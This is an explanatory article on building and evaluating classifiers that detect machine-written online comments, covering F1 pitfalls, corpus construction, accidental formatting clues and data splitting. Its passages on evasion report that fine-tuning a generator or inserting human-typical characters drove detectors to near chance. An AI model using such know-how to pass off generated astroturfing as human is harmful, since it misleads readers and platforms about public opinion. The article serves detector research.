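# Fine-tuned classifiers for detecting machine-written online comments, and what an average F1 score can hide

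## The detection task and its two kinds of error

Machine-comment detection is the task of deciding whether a person or a language model wrote an online comment. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which also lets it write replies, reviews and opinions on request. The usual detection tool is a classifier, a program that labels each comment as human or machine. Researchers tend to grade classifiers with a single number, the F1 score, and often report values above 0.9. That number combines two kinds of error, which harm different people. The classifier can mistake a machine comment for a human one, or flag a comment that a person wrote.

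### Why anyone sorts comments by origin

One worry is astroturfing, or making it look as if many people support or oppose something. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, point out that the opinion in an astroturfed post need not be false, so methods for spotting disinformation don't help against it. Astroturfing misrepresents how many people hold the opinion, so it is worth knowing where each post came from.

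In 2023, a UK government consultation on smoking and youth vaping received 118,756 responses, of which the health department identified 90,835 as fraudulent, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Almost all of the fraudulent responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Four in five of the remaining 28,000 or so respondents supported restrictions, so removing the fraudulent responses reversed the apparent balance of opinion. Automated submissions don't necessarily contain text from a language model, however. A script can submit one hand-written paragraph many thousands of times, and a check for duplicates would find the copies without a classifier. Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026) reports a case that did involve generated text,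 concerning the $111 billion deal between Paramount and Warner Bros.

Others post machine-written comments to sell things. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes brands that post stealth marketing on Reddit because chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini draw on its forums when they make recommendations. The brands are trying to influence the chatbots more than the people reading the thread.

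Social scientists care about detection for a different reason. Some use language models as stand-ins for human participants, for instance to simulate an argument on a social network, and the simulation is useful only if the models write roughly as people do. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) warns that if a classifier can pick out the synthetic posts, research that relies on them may inherit systematic biases.

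Platforms already act on the output of detectors. Hutchinson (2026) reported in November 2026, in *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments*, that LinkedIn had added classifiers that mark suspected AI comments as less valuable. LinkedIn ranks these comments lower in the default view rather than deleting them, and its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said that views of "slop" comments had fallen by more than 20% in testing. LinkedIn is targeting low-value commenting more than machine authorship. Srinivasan had said in July that using AI isn't always bad and that many people refine their thoughts with it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). The classifiers also use how fast and how often an account comments, according to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*, which makes their job easier than that of a detector that sees only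 the text.

### Generator, detector and fine-tuning

The generator is the language model that writes the machine comments. The detector is the classifier that labels a comment as human-written or machine-written. Both are usually transformers, a type of neural network.

A generator such as GPT produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Many detectors start instead from an encoder model. The best-known is BERT, from 2019. An encoder takes in the whole comment at once and turns each token into a list of numbers that also reflects the words on both sides of it. As Tseng, Verberne and van der Putten (2023) explain in *ChatGPT as a commenter to the news*, BERT's developers hid random tokens in a large body of text and trained the model to recover them from the context. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence followed another. RoBERTa, a later variant,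 drops the sentence task and trains on longer sequences in larger batches. Tseng and colleagues used RobBERT, a Dutch model of the RoBERTa type, because the comments they studied came from a Dutch news site.

The encoder must still learn to distinguish human comments from machine-written ones through fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on examples of one task or style. A researcher adds a small output layer to the encoder, feeds it comments whose origin is known, and adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step so that its outputs move towards the correct labels. The finished detector gives each comment a score and labels it machine-written if the score is above a threshold.

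Generators can be fine-tuned too. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on up to 2,000 real tweets so that it would write more like a Twitter user and less like an assistant. "Fine-tuned model" can therefore mean either a detector or a generator in this literature, and it helps to check which one a paper means. Fine-tuning the detector usually makes detection easier, while fine-tuning the generator usually makes it harder.

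Some detectors need no labelled comments for training. Binoculars, for example, computes one statistic from the word probabilities of two public language models and compares it with a cut-off. Dawkins and colleagues tested several such detectors alongside fine-tuned ones.

### Four outcomes, and the scores people compute from them

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 human comments and 1,000 machine comments. The detector flags 900 of the machine comments and, by mistake, 50 of the human ones. (The numbers are invented, but they are in the range that published detectors reach.) Every comment falls into one of four cells:

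| | Labelled machine | Labelled human | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine comments | 900 caught | 100 missed | 1,000 |
| Human comments | 50 false alarms | 950 left alone | 1,000 |
| Total | 950 | 1,050 | 2,000 |

Each class has its own recall and precision. Recall, calculated along a row, is the share of comments in the class that the classifier labeled correctly. Precision, calculated down a column, is the share of comments assigned to the class that actually belong to it.

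- Machine recall: 900 / 1,000 = 0.900
- Machine precision: 900 / 950 = 0.947
- Human recall: 950 / 1,000 = 0.950
- Human precision: 950 / 1,050 = 0.905

The miss rate is one minus machine recall, here 10%. The false alarm rate is one minus human recall, here 5%. Each rate is calculated from a single row, so it doesn't depend on the mix of human and machine comments in the test set. Precision does, so the two precision figures above hold only for an even mix.

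F1 combines precision and recall for one class. It is their harmonic mean, an average that sits closer to the smaller of the two numbers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 2 × 0.947 × 0.900 / (0.947 + 0.900) = 0.923 for the machine class and 2 × 0.905 × 0.950 / (0.905 + 0.950) = 0.927 for the human class. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.925. A paper might report only the macro-F1, which would be the same if the detector had missed 50 machine comments and flagged 100 human ones.

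Many papers call the two error cells "false positives" and "false negatives", but which is which depends on the class treated as positive, and papers differ. In discussions of moderation, the positive class is normally "machine", just as a positive medical test means that the disease was found. A false positive is then a human comment that the detector flagged, and the table has 50 of them. But Tseng and colleagues coded human comments as 1 and GPT comments as 0, so in their text a false positive is a GPT comment that passed as human. By that definition, the same table has 100 false positives.

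A reader who sees "false positive rate: 5%" may conclude that one human commenter in twenty is wrongly flagged, when the author meant that one machine comment in twenty goes undetected. Using the words "miss" and "false alarm" avoids this confusion, as does reporting recall for each class by name.

Company announcements are often harder to interpret than papers. LinkedIn said that in early tests its system correctly flagged generic posts 94% of the time. The Next Web noted that the company had shared no data on false positives, meaning legitimate posts wrongly flagged. The 94% is probably recall for generic posts, though it could also be precision or overall accuracy. If it is recall, it is compatible with any false alarm rate, since a system that flagged every post on the site would score 100%. The later figure of 20% fewer views doesn't show how accurate the classifier is either, because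 it depends on both how many comments the classifier flags and how far the ranking pushes them down.

### Moderation tool or measuring instrument

People put detectors to two quite different uses, and the same score can be good news in one and bad news in the other.

A moderator uses a detector to decide what to do with individual comments. A miss leaves a machine-written comment in the discussion, and a false alarm leads the moderator to demote or remove a comment that a person wrote. The moderator wants both error rates to be low on the comments the site actually receives.

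Researchers can use a detector to measure how human-like a generator is, without acting on individual comments. Tseng and colleagues defined "human-like" loosely as hard to distinguish from human, fine-tuned detectors on comments from GPT-3.5 and from real readers, and looked for the prompt that gave the lowest detection scores. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) used a fuller version of this method in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They had nine open-weight models imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. For each model, they mixed the generated replies with an equal number of human ones, trained a BERT classifier on part of the mixture and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with three random seeds and averaged the accuracy. Accuracy near 50%, the level of random guessing, would suggest successful mimicry. When the prompts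 described the user to be imitated, the classifier's accuracy was at least 85% for every model.

Human judges can take the place of a classifier. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants saw one real Reddit conversation and one generated by language models, and had to say which was human. Pagan and colleagues regard this kind of test as too easy to pass, because people miss cues that a classifier picks up. That seems right when testing whether generated text is the same as human text, but human judges are better for testing whether it will fool readers.

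When a classifier does the measuring, high and low scores don't carry equal weight as evidence, and a little algebra makes the asymmetry exact. Write *r* for machine recall and *f* for the false alarm rate. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, accuracy is the average of the two recalls:

accuracy = (*r* + 1 − *f*) / 2, so *r* − *f* = 2 × accuracy − 1

In the worked table, the gap *r* − *f* is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. If the generator produced exactly the comments people do, with the same frequencies, any rule would flag human and machine comments equally often, and the gap would be zero apart from chance. A large gap on comments the detector did not train on therefore shows that the two sets of comments differ. The size of the difference is the largest gap that *any* rule could achieve, which statisticians call the total variation distance. A given detector's gap is only a lower bound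 on that distance. A gap of 0.85 shows that the distance is at least about 0.85, but a gap of zero leaves open whether the two sets differ at all.

Experiments by Dawkins and colleagues show how low that floor can be. They tested several detectors on tweet-style posts from GPT-4o, using balanced sets, before and after fine-tuning the generator on 2,000 tweets. The formula above gives the gaps in the last column from the detectors' accuracies.

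| Generator | Detector | Accuracy | *r* − *f* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, base | OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, off the shelf | 38.0% | −0.24 |
| GPT-4o, base | The same detector, fine-tuned on matching posts | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | GPTZero, a commercial detector | 49.4% | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | Binoculars, cut-off set on matching posts | 49.1% | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | RoBERTa detector, fine-tuned on matching posts | 71.6% | 0.43 |

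A better-prepared detector could separate GPT-4o's posts from human ones almost perfectly, though someone who had only the 38.0% might have concluded that they were indistinguishable. The fine-tuned generator is a less extreme case. GPTZero and Binoculars did no better than chance on its posts, but there was a difference of at least 0.43, and possibly more, for a detector to find. Human readers scored 53.9% on posts from this generator.

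The coin-flip results are still bad news for moderators, who have to rely on the detectors available to them even if a better one could exist. It is reasonable to conclude from such results that the detectors tested can't catch a generator's comments, but it is a mistake to conclude that the generator writes like a person.

Pagan and colleagues give another reason not to make that inference. Llama-3.1-8B and Apertus were among the models that were harder for their BERT classifier to detect, but they were also among those whose topical and emotional vocabulary differed from human users' in the most categories. When better prompts, combined for some models with fine-tuning of the generator, made replies less detectable, the replies also moved further in meaning from what the real user had written. On Reddit, the median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20.

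A high score shows only that a classifier can tell machine comments from human ones in a particular sample. Pagan and colleagues found that adding examples of a user's earlier replies to the prompt cut the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6% for nearly all models, and that adding relevant context from the user's earlier posts cut it by a further 2 to 10%. A score obtained with a plain prompt is therefore weak evidence of how detectable the same generator would be with a good one. The classifier may also be relying on a superficial difference. Dawkins and colleagues compared emoji use in GPT-4o's base posts and in human tweets, on a scale where +1 would mean that every machine post had more emojis than every human one. The result was 0.92, so a detector could get much of the way to 99.9% by counting emojis. After the generator was fine-tuned, the figure was 0.05.

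## Building the training set of human and machine comments

A detector learns whatever differences separate the human and machine comments in its training set. Some come from how people and language models write, and the rest from how the builder put the set together. The builder has to separate these two kinds of difference because the training process does not.

In *XDAC*, Go, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe these choices in some detail for a corpus of Korean news comments, with 1.3 million written by humans and 1 million by 14 generators (an appendix gives 1.8 million for the detection experiments). Their detector, also named XDAC, reached an F1 of 98.5% on a balanced test set. Although they built the corpus carefully, it still contained large accidental differences between the human and machine comments.

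### Human comments

It is safest to collect comments from the platform where the detector will run. *MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) reused human posts from Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp, and found that the choice of training platform affected how well detectors performed. Text length is one reason to expect this. The Korean comments average 51 characters, while GPTZero normally requires at least 250.

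Go and colleagues used the official interfaces of major Korean news platforms to collect comments from articles with at least 15 comments. They kept comments of 15 to 280 characters or 4 to 50 words. The detector therefore never trained on one-word reactions, long arguments, or comments on articles that drew little discussion, so its results can't be assumed to apply to them.

They also removed duplicate, deleted and hidden comments. If 500 accounts paste the same slogan, a corpus with duplicates contains 500 "human" examples of it, and the detector may learn to treat the slogan as a sign of human writing. Old comments can also come from scripts, so "human" in these corpora means "not from a modern language model".

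The usual way to secure that is by date. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Go and colleagues took their human comments from earlier that year. Dawkins and colleagues used tweets from before March 2022. Later comments may include machine text under a human label, which damages both training and testing. In training, it teaches the detector to let some machine comments pass. In testing, it makes the detector look worse than it is. If a share *c* of the "human" test comments is really machine-written, the false alarm rate that the builder measures is

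measured rate = (1 − *c*) × *f* + *c* × *r*

where *f* is the true false alarm rate and *r* is machine recall. With *f* = 5%, *r* = 90% and only 5% of the labels wrong, the measured rate is 9.25%, nearly double the true one.

Text collected early can still be mislabelled later. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, checked the prepared files of DetectRL, a widely used detection benchmark. In one evaluation file, 336 of the 1,008 records labelled human contained machine text. In the matching training file, 10,847 of 32,574 did, also a third. (The paper's main text describes the error the other way round, but the appendix gives the counts.) The labels were correct in the source corpus, so the error arose when the files were built. If we added 1,008 correctly labelled machine texts to that evaluation file, a flawless detector would get a human recall of 67% and a macro-F1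 of 0.83.

The drawback of old comments is that they discuss old topics. Go and colleagues listed the phrases that most often marked a comment as human, using an explanation method that estimates how much each piece of a text contributed to the detector's decision. The list includes laughter and trailing dots, along with "Democratic Party", "member of the National Assembly" and mentions of South Korea's 19th and 20th presidents. Those are good clues to a human commenter in 2022, but people comment on other politicians now. Conversely, if only the machine comments in a training set mention something that happened after 2022, the detector may treat any mention of it as a sign of a machine and flag people who discuss it. Go and colleagues did not measure how quickly their human comments become outdated. A builder could measure this with a small set of recent comments from known people, kept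 out of training and used only to estimate the false alarm rate.

### Machine comments

The builder has to generate the machine comments, starting with a choice of generators. Tseng and colleagues used only GPT-3.5 for their Dutch news comments. A detector trained on a single generator may learn patterns specific to that generator. Dawkins and colleagues trained a RoBERTa detector on tweets by GPT-4o-mini, and it scored 99.8% on that generator but 71.3% on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. The loss was much smaller in the other direction, with a detector trained on the Llama tweets scoring 94.6% on GPT-4o-mini. It is hard to predict which generator will transfer well, which is a reason to include many. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) makes the broader point that a detector with a high score has learned what the AI texts in its training data look like, which may not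 be what AI text looks like in general.

Go and colleagues used 14 models from seven families: four GPT versions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two models that the Korean company Naver trained for Korean, and six open models. All date from 2024 or earlier, so the machine half of the corpus is ageing too, and anyone reusing it should add comments from current models.

They prompted the generator to write briefly and informally, with emojis, small textual variations, natural emotion, and special characters for emphasis. Each prompt also specified one of several dozen sentiments, such as gratitude to the author or doubts about the sources. Some prompts gave no other context, while others included the news article, the article with real comments, or an opinion to express.

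Safety guardrails blocked 11.8% of the prompts or made them fail. The missing comments are probably more hostile and inflammatory than the rest, because guardrails react to such requests, and these are the comments a moderator might most want to catch. A manipulator with a more compliant model can still generate them, and the detector will have been trained on few examples.

### Paraphrase, example, or topic and stance

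How the builder prompts the generator matters about as much as which generator it is. Dawkins and colleagues compared the main options on tweets.

In paraphrasing, researchers give a model a human post and ask it to restate the content in other words. Macko and colleagues built all of MultiSocial this way, with seven generators and three rounds of paraphrase for each post. This method controls for topic because every machine post has a human counterpart on the same subject, so a detector can't succeed by learning that the machine posts are about climate and the human ones about football. But it represents misuse poorly, since someone running an astroturfing campaign this way would need an existing post for every new one and three calls to the model to rewrite it.

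Prompting from an example also starts from a human post, but the instruction is to write ten different posts with the same message. This method is cheap enough for a real campaign to use and still controls for topic.

A topic-and-stance prompt gives the generator a summary of the human post instead of the post itself. Dawkins and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise each tweet's main topic and the author's position, then asked the generator to write a casual tweet from that summary. They argue that this is much closer to how an influence campaign works, where the operator has a message and wants many posts that express it. The generated tweets still match the human ones in topic because each summary comes from a real tweet. This looks like the best choice for a builder who can use only one method.

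The prompts gave quite different results, even for a RoBERTa detector that had trained on posts of the same kind:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase, one round | 90.0% | 94.1% |
| Paraphrase, three rounds | 94.0% | 97.2% |
| Ten variations on an example | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| Topic and stance | 99.9% | 99.2% |

The most realistic prompt produced the posts that were easiest to detect. Including a human post in the prompt seems to make the output's style more human, and further rounds of paraphrase reduce that effect. Realistic misuse is still not necessarily easy to catch, because a campaign can also put real posts in its prompts or fine-tune its generator on them. A training set should therefore mix prompt types, and the builder should store the generator, prompt and topic with every machine comment. Without those labels, nobody can later work out which generators,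 prompts or topics account for the comments the classifier misses.

### Accidental clues

An accidental clue is a difference between the classes that comes from how the builder made the data. The tweets that Dawkins and colleagues collected had an obvious one. Their human tweets on feminism came from datasets that other researchers had gathered by searching for particular hashtags, so each contained at least one of five tags. The generators didn't use those tags consistently, which made detection trivial. To fix this, Dawkins and colleagues dropped any pair in which the human tweet met the search rule but the machine tweet didn't. They also removed links and @mentions from both classes, because the fine-tuned generators produced unrealistic ones that a serious operator could easily replace.

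Chatbots also leave stock openings, refusals and similar leftovers in their texts. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, searched DetectRL for them. Of the texts by Claude-instant, an older Anthropic model, 94.7% opened with "Here is" or similar. A RoBERTa detector trained on the Claude data had an accuracy of 99.9%. They then put a sentence of this type ("Here is a 7 sentence abstract for the provided article title:") in front of 560 human texts. The detector labelled 492 of them as machine-written, so human recall fell to 12.1%. After they removed the leftovers from the training data and retrained the detector, it mislabelled only 16.

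Careless posters sometimes leave such a sentence in, so it is real evidence when it appears in a comment section. But a plain text search will find it, and a detector that learns to rely on it may learn less about everything else. In this case, though, detectors trained on the original data did about as well on other domains as those trained on the cleaned data.

The Korean corpus has subtler clues. Go and colleagues counted formatting and repetition in the human and machine comments, and four raters judged the sentiment of a small sample. The last column below, calculated from the two percentages before it, gives the accuracy of a rule that labels a comment human if it has the feature and machine if it doesn't, assuming equal numbers of each.

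| Feature | Human comments | Machine comments | Accuracy of the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line break | 10.2% | 0.001% | 55% |
| Double space | 19.1% | 1.1% | 59% |
| Any such formatting | 26.1% | 1.1% | 62% |
| Repeated characters | 51.7% | 11.6% | 70% |
| Rated negative | 77.9% | 37.9% | 70% |

The line break is the most extreme of these. It is about 10,000 times as common in human comments, so a comment that contains one is almost certainly human. Yet a rule based on line breaks alone is barely better than a coin flip, because nine in ten human comments have none. A clue like this has little effect on an average score, even though it determines how the comments that contain it are classified.

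Raters had trouble telling the machine comments from the human ones. They judged 67.1% of the machine comments to be human-written, compared with 72.9% of the human comments.

### What the clues contributed to XDAC

Go and colleagues used these differences to adapt KcBERT, an encoder for Korean comments. A tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, normally treats line breaks and extra spaces as separators and discards them, so the team added tokens for spaces, line breaks and tabs. They also added tokens for 560 special characters, a rule that turns a run of five laughing characters into the character plus the number 5, and 300 phrases that they had identified with their explanation method as typical of people or of models.

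The researchers then ran an ablation, removing parts of the detector to measure how much each contributed. F1 was 98.5% for the full detector, 98.0% without the phrases, 96.3% without the encoding of repeated characters and formatting, and 95.3% without either. The detector thus scored high even without these additions, which closed about two thirds of the remaining gap to 100%. The encoding of repetition and formatting contributed more than the phrases.

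Adding the features raised machine recall from 92.1% to 99.3% but lowered human recall from 98.8% to 97.4%. The false alarm rate, the share of human comments wrongly flagged as machine-written, therefore more than doubled, from 1.2% to 2.6%, while F1 rose by 3.2 points.

The stripped-down detector that scored 95.3% still processed the original comments, with their laughter and repeated punctuation, through an ordinary tokenizer. The ablation therefore doesn't show how XDAC would score without the accidental clues. Measuring that would require cleaning the comments themselves and training the detector again.

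### Whether a clue will last

The usefulness of the line-break clue depends on why machine comments lack line breaks. Go and colleagues attribute this to how developers preprocess the training data of language models, but the prompt seems at least as likely a cause. By default, it asked for ten comments at once as a list of quoted strings, which leaves little room for a line break inside a comment. Language models don't generally omit line breaks. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that in another detection dataset, one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models put double line breaks in almost every text. If the prompt is the cause, asking for one comment at a time could produce line breaks, and the clue would disappear or even reverse.

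Double spaces are also fragile because web browsers display a run of spaces as one, so a program that copies comments from the visible page gets different text from one that uses the site's official interface. A comment box that trims spaces would have the same effect. In either case, about a fifth of human comments could lose the double spaces that almost guaranteed them a human label in training. The classifier would then flag some of them as machine-written, and the original test score doesn't show how many.

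Repeated characters are more likely to reflect a real difference between human and machine comments. The generators produced far fewer of them than people did, even though the prompts asked for emotion and informality. Repeated characters are part of the text itself and survive copying, but they are also easy to add. XDAC still detected over 96% of machine comments after Go and colleagues attached 20 typically human characters to them, but only 14.6% after they scattered such characters into 20% of the gaps between letters. Comments altered that heavily look odd to a reader, so this is an extreme test, but anyone with a script could make milder changes.

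The best evidence on how formatting clues affect detectors comes from English scientific texts, so the numbers may not apply to comments. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten sets of human and machine-written abstracts, introductions and peer reviews. In three sets of abstracts from a preprint server, the human texts kept their source files' line breaks at about 76 characters, while the generated texts were unbroken blocks. In one of those sets, checking only for a double space was enough to classify the texts with 99% accuracy.

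A RoBERTa detector trained on any of these three sets scored a macro-F1 above 0.99 on texts from the same set. On four other sets without the formatting difference, it scored 0.333, the score a detector gets on an even mix by giving every text the same label. Voznyuk and Grabovoy then gave both classes the same formatting before training. The average score on the original sets fell by 0.225, while the score on the other four rose to 0.652.

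The choice of encoder also matters because some tokenizers discard line breaks. DeBERTa, whose tokenizer does this, scored only 0.69 to 0.77 on the same three sets. The gap could be mistaken for RoBERTa being much better at recognising machine prose. Go and colleagues also started with a tokenizer that discarded line breaks, but they deliberately restored them, which is reasonable if the live site preserves formatting and risky if it doesn't.

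### The mismatch in mood

The sentiment figures come from only 70 human and 140 machine comments, so sampling error alone could shift each by eight to ten points. The 40-point gap is far too large for sampling error to explain.

The human and machine comments differ in sentiment partly because Go and colleagues balanced the machine half of their test set across sentiments, whereas the real comment section was mostly negative. The generators widened the gap by sometimes writing milder comments than the prompts requested. GPT-4o judged that comments matched the requested sentiment 84.4% of the time for positive prompts and 67.2% of the time for negative ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often wrote neutral comments in response to negative prompts.

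If the machine comments in the training set are friendlier than the human ones, a detector can learn to treat friendliness as a sign of a machine. It is then more likely to wrongly flag a reader who thanks the journalist than one who insults a politician, and more likely to miss a campaign of angry machine comments. To avoid that, the builder can draw the sentiment for each prompt from the human comments under the same article, then rate the sentiment of a sample of the output, because a model prompted for an angry comment may not produce one.

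### Checks to run before trusting a score

The simplest check is to measure how well length alone separates the classes. In the Korean corpus, both classes average 11 words, but the standard deviation is 11 words for people and 4 for machines, because people write both very short and very long comments. Machine comments average 44 characters with a standard deviation of 18, so a rule could label everything between 26 and 62 characters as machine-written. Assuming a bell curve for machine lengths and a skewed (log-normal) one for human lengths, a rough estimate is that this range holds 68% of machine comments and 38% of human ones, which would make the rule about 65% accurate. A baseline that only tests whether longer comments are more often human would miss most of this difference, so it should use length bands or a decision tree.

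The next step is to train a simple classifier on the form of the comments, without their words. Voznyuk and Grabovoy used logistic regression on 27 features, such as word and sentence lengths and the rates of punctuation, digits, capitals and line breaks. It scored between 0.833 and 0.997 macro-F1 on their ten sets. *SV-Detect* (2026) has a similar list that adds markup for bold and italics, stock connectives like "Moreover" and leftover chatbot phrases. If such a baseline comes close to the real detector, the detector's high score is weak evidence that it has learned anything deeper about machine writing. A high baseline isn't proof of failure, however. Across the ten sets, it did not predict how badly a detector would do on other data, and some surface differences, such as the longer or shorter words that models use, are real features of style.

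The builder can estimate how much the detector relies on formatting by comparing its scores with and without normalisation. This step replaces every line break and run of spaces with one space, and converts curly quotes and long dashes to plain ones, in both classes before training and testing. A separate run that also shortens repeated characters is worthwhile, because those may be real style that the builder might want to keep.

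A detector that somebody else trained may be impossible to retrain, so it needs a different test. Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed only the formatting of machine-written abstracts to match that of human ones. This reversed 42 to 58% of one public ChatGPT detector's correct machine labels on the three preprint sets, after they subtracted the effect of a similar edit that kept the machine formatting. A tester can easily do the same with comments by adding line breaks and double spaces to machine comments at the rates people use them, removing them from human comments, and counting how many labels change in each class.

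## Training the classifier and splitting the data for a fair test

After collecting and cleaning the comments, the builder can turn an encoder into a detector with little code, usually in less than a day on one graphics processor. Choosing which comments to hold out for testing takes more thought, because the same detector can score close to 100% on one test set and much lower on another.

### From encoder to detector

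The tokenizer puts a special marker before the comment's tokens, and the encoder produces a list of numbers for the marker too (768 in BERT base). This list draws on the whole comment, so it can serve as a summary.

The added output layer (the classification layer) turns this summary into two raw scores, *h* for human and *m* for machine. Each is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers plus a constant, so the layer adds only 1,538 adjustable numbers to an encoder that has about 110 million. A function called softmax converts the raw scores into a machine score between 0 and 1:

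*p* = exp(*m*) / (exp(*m*) + exp(*h*))

With *m* = 0.9 and *h* = −0.5, for example, *p* is 0.802.

The new layer starts with random weights, so its first scores mean nothing. Training improves them by reducing a penalty called cross-entropy. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MGTEVAL*, give the standard formula, in which the label *y* is 1 for a machine comment and 0 for a human one. For a single comment it is

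loss = −[*y* × ln(*p*) + (1 − *y*) × ln(1 − *p*)]

If the comment that scored 0.802 is machine-written, the loss is −ln(0.802) = 0.22. If a person wrote it, the loss is −ln(0.198) = 1.62. A human comment that scored 0.99 would have a loss of 4.61, so training penalizes confident mistakes most. The formula is symmetric between the classes, so a missed machine-written comment adds as much loss as an equally confident false alarm, even if the builder cares far more about one of them.

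After each small batch of comments, the training program calculates how the average loss depends on each weight in the encoder and the new layer. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of the shift. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

Published training recipes don't differ much. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a plain RoBERTa on several detection benchmarks. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared five encoders on answers to questions.

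| Source | Encoder | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shen and colleagues | RoBERTa-base | 0.00002 | 32 | 3 |
| Baidya and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa and others | 0.00002 | 32 | 1 |
| Go and colleagues | KcBERT | 0.0001 | 256 | Up to 10 |

The learning rates are small because the encoder already represents language well and large updates would destroy that. Training doesn't take many updates, either. Baidya and colleagues trained RoBERTa on about 33,000 answers in a single pass, or roughly 1,000 batches, and it reached an AUROC of 0.999 on answers from the same source. AUROC is the chance that a random machine-written text scores higher than a random human-written one.

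With more epochs, the detector starts to memorise its training comments. The builder therefore saves a copy of the detector (a checkpoint) after each epoch and keeps the one that does best on a validation set, which is separate from the test set. Go and colleagues chose the checkpoint by accuracy, and Baidya and colleagues chose it by AUROC. Accuracy depends on the threshold, while AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks the comments, so the checkpoint with the best accuracy may not have the best AUROC.

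The test set should play no part in these choices. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 benchmark datasets, found that using test results to pick the model, its settings or the random seed inflated AUROC by 0.013 to 0.045, which is a large difference when the competing detectors all score above 0.95.

The finished detector's score can be trusted as a probability only on comments like those in training. Baidya and colleagues trained RoBERTa on ChatGPT's answers and tested it on a different set of questions with answers by Mistral-7B. The detector still ranked machine texts above human ones well, with an AUROC of 0.974, but its cut-off worked much less well. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 79.7% because the average score of a human text had risen from 0.06 to 0.41.

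### What the detector can learn from a short comment

A comment of eleven words has no paragraph structure and hardly any variation in sentence length, so the detector has to rely on word choice, phrasing and punctuation. Besides KcBERT, Go and colleagues trained a much simpler network that looks only at short runs of neighbouring text. These cues were enough for it to reach an F1 of 93.1%, against 95.3% for KcBERT without added features. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* likewise reports that tf-idf, which counts words and gives less weight to common ones, worked surprisingly well at picking out replies from prompted models on X.

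Typical machine phrases mattered more to the detector than typical human ones, though. Go and colleagues listed 200 phrases typical of each class in 80,000 training comments. The machine phrases, such as the Korean for "it seems" and "about", occurred 182,310 times, and their explanation method marked half of those occurrences as important to the detector's decision. The human phrases occurred 65,435 times, and only 19% of those occurrences were marked as important. The detector seems to recognise machine comments by a fairly small set of recurring phrases and human comments by more varied signs.

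Some comments don't contain enough evidence for any detector to identify their source. If people and generators write "Great article, thank you" equally often, the text alone can't show which of them wrote a particular copy.

### Why a random split flatters the detector

A test score predicts how well the detector will do on new comments only if the test comments differ from the training comments as much as the new ones will. The simplest way to split the data is to shuffle all the comments and set aside, say, 10% for testing. This measures how well the detector handles more comments from the same articles, generators, prompts and months as the training set, but comments on a live site will soon differ in all four.

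Go and colleagues' prompt requested ten comments at a time, all with the same target sentiment and, in many cases, about the same article. If a builder sets aside 10% of these comments at random for testing, an average of 8.1 of the other nine comments from a test comment's batch will be in the training set. Comments in a batch share names, arguments and often turns of phrase, so the detector can classify the test comment correctly by recognising its batch.

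Human comments leak in the same way, since people under one article repeat its names and each other's slogans. If most of the training comments that mention a certain bridge closure are machine-written, the detector can learn to treat the bridge's name as a sign of machine writing. That helps it classify the remaining comments under the article but is useless or harmful everywhere else.

As an invented example, suppose that a detector can classify 85% of comments correctly by style alone, and that recognising the article or batch corrects half of its mistakes. Its accuracy would be 92.5% on a random split but 85% on new articles, so its real error rate would be 15%, twice the measured 7.5%.

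Go and colleagues kept their training and test data separate, and balanced the machine comments in the test set by generator, sentiment and temperature (a setting that controls how varied the output is). Neither step guarantees that all comments from one article or one call to a generator are in the same set. Their scores therefore apply to new comments from the same 14 generators and the same style of prompt, possibly on articles whose other comments were in the training data.

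The remedy is to keep related comments on the same side of the split. Shen and colleagues kept all reviews of the same scientific paper together when they divided their training and validation data. Bhushan, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Short Answers and Effects on Learner Performance*, split by student, because each student had written several answers. Comments are normally grouped by article or thread, along with every machine comment generated for it. Prolific commenters also have recognisable habits, so it is worth removing their comments from the training data if they appear in the test set.

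*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which deals with the same problem in other kinds of text, recommends using a hash, a fixed number computed from each unit's identifier, to assign the unit to one side of the split. An article then stays on the same side when the dataset grows, whereas a new shuffle could move it. Balancing topics between the classes is no substitute for splitting the data this way. In one of that project's datasets, balancing removed the topic clue but not the leak between items from the same snapshot of a web page.

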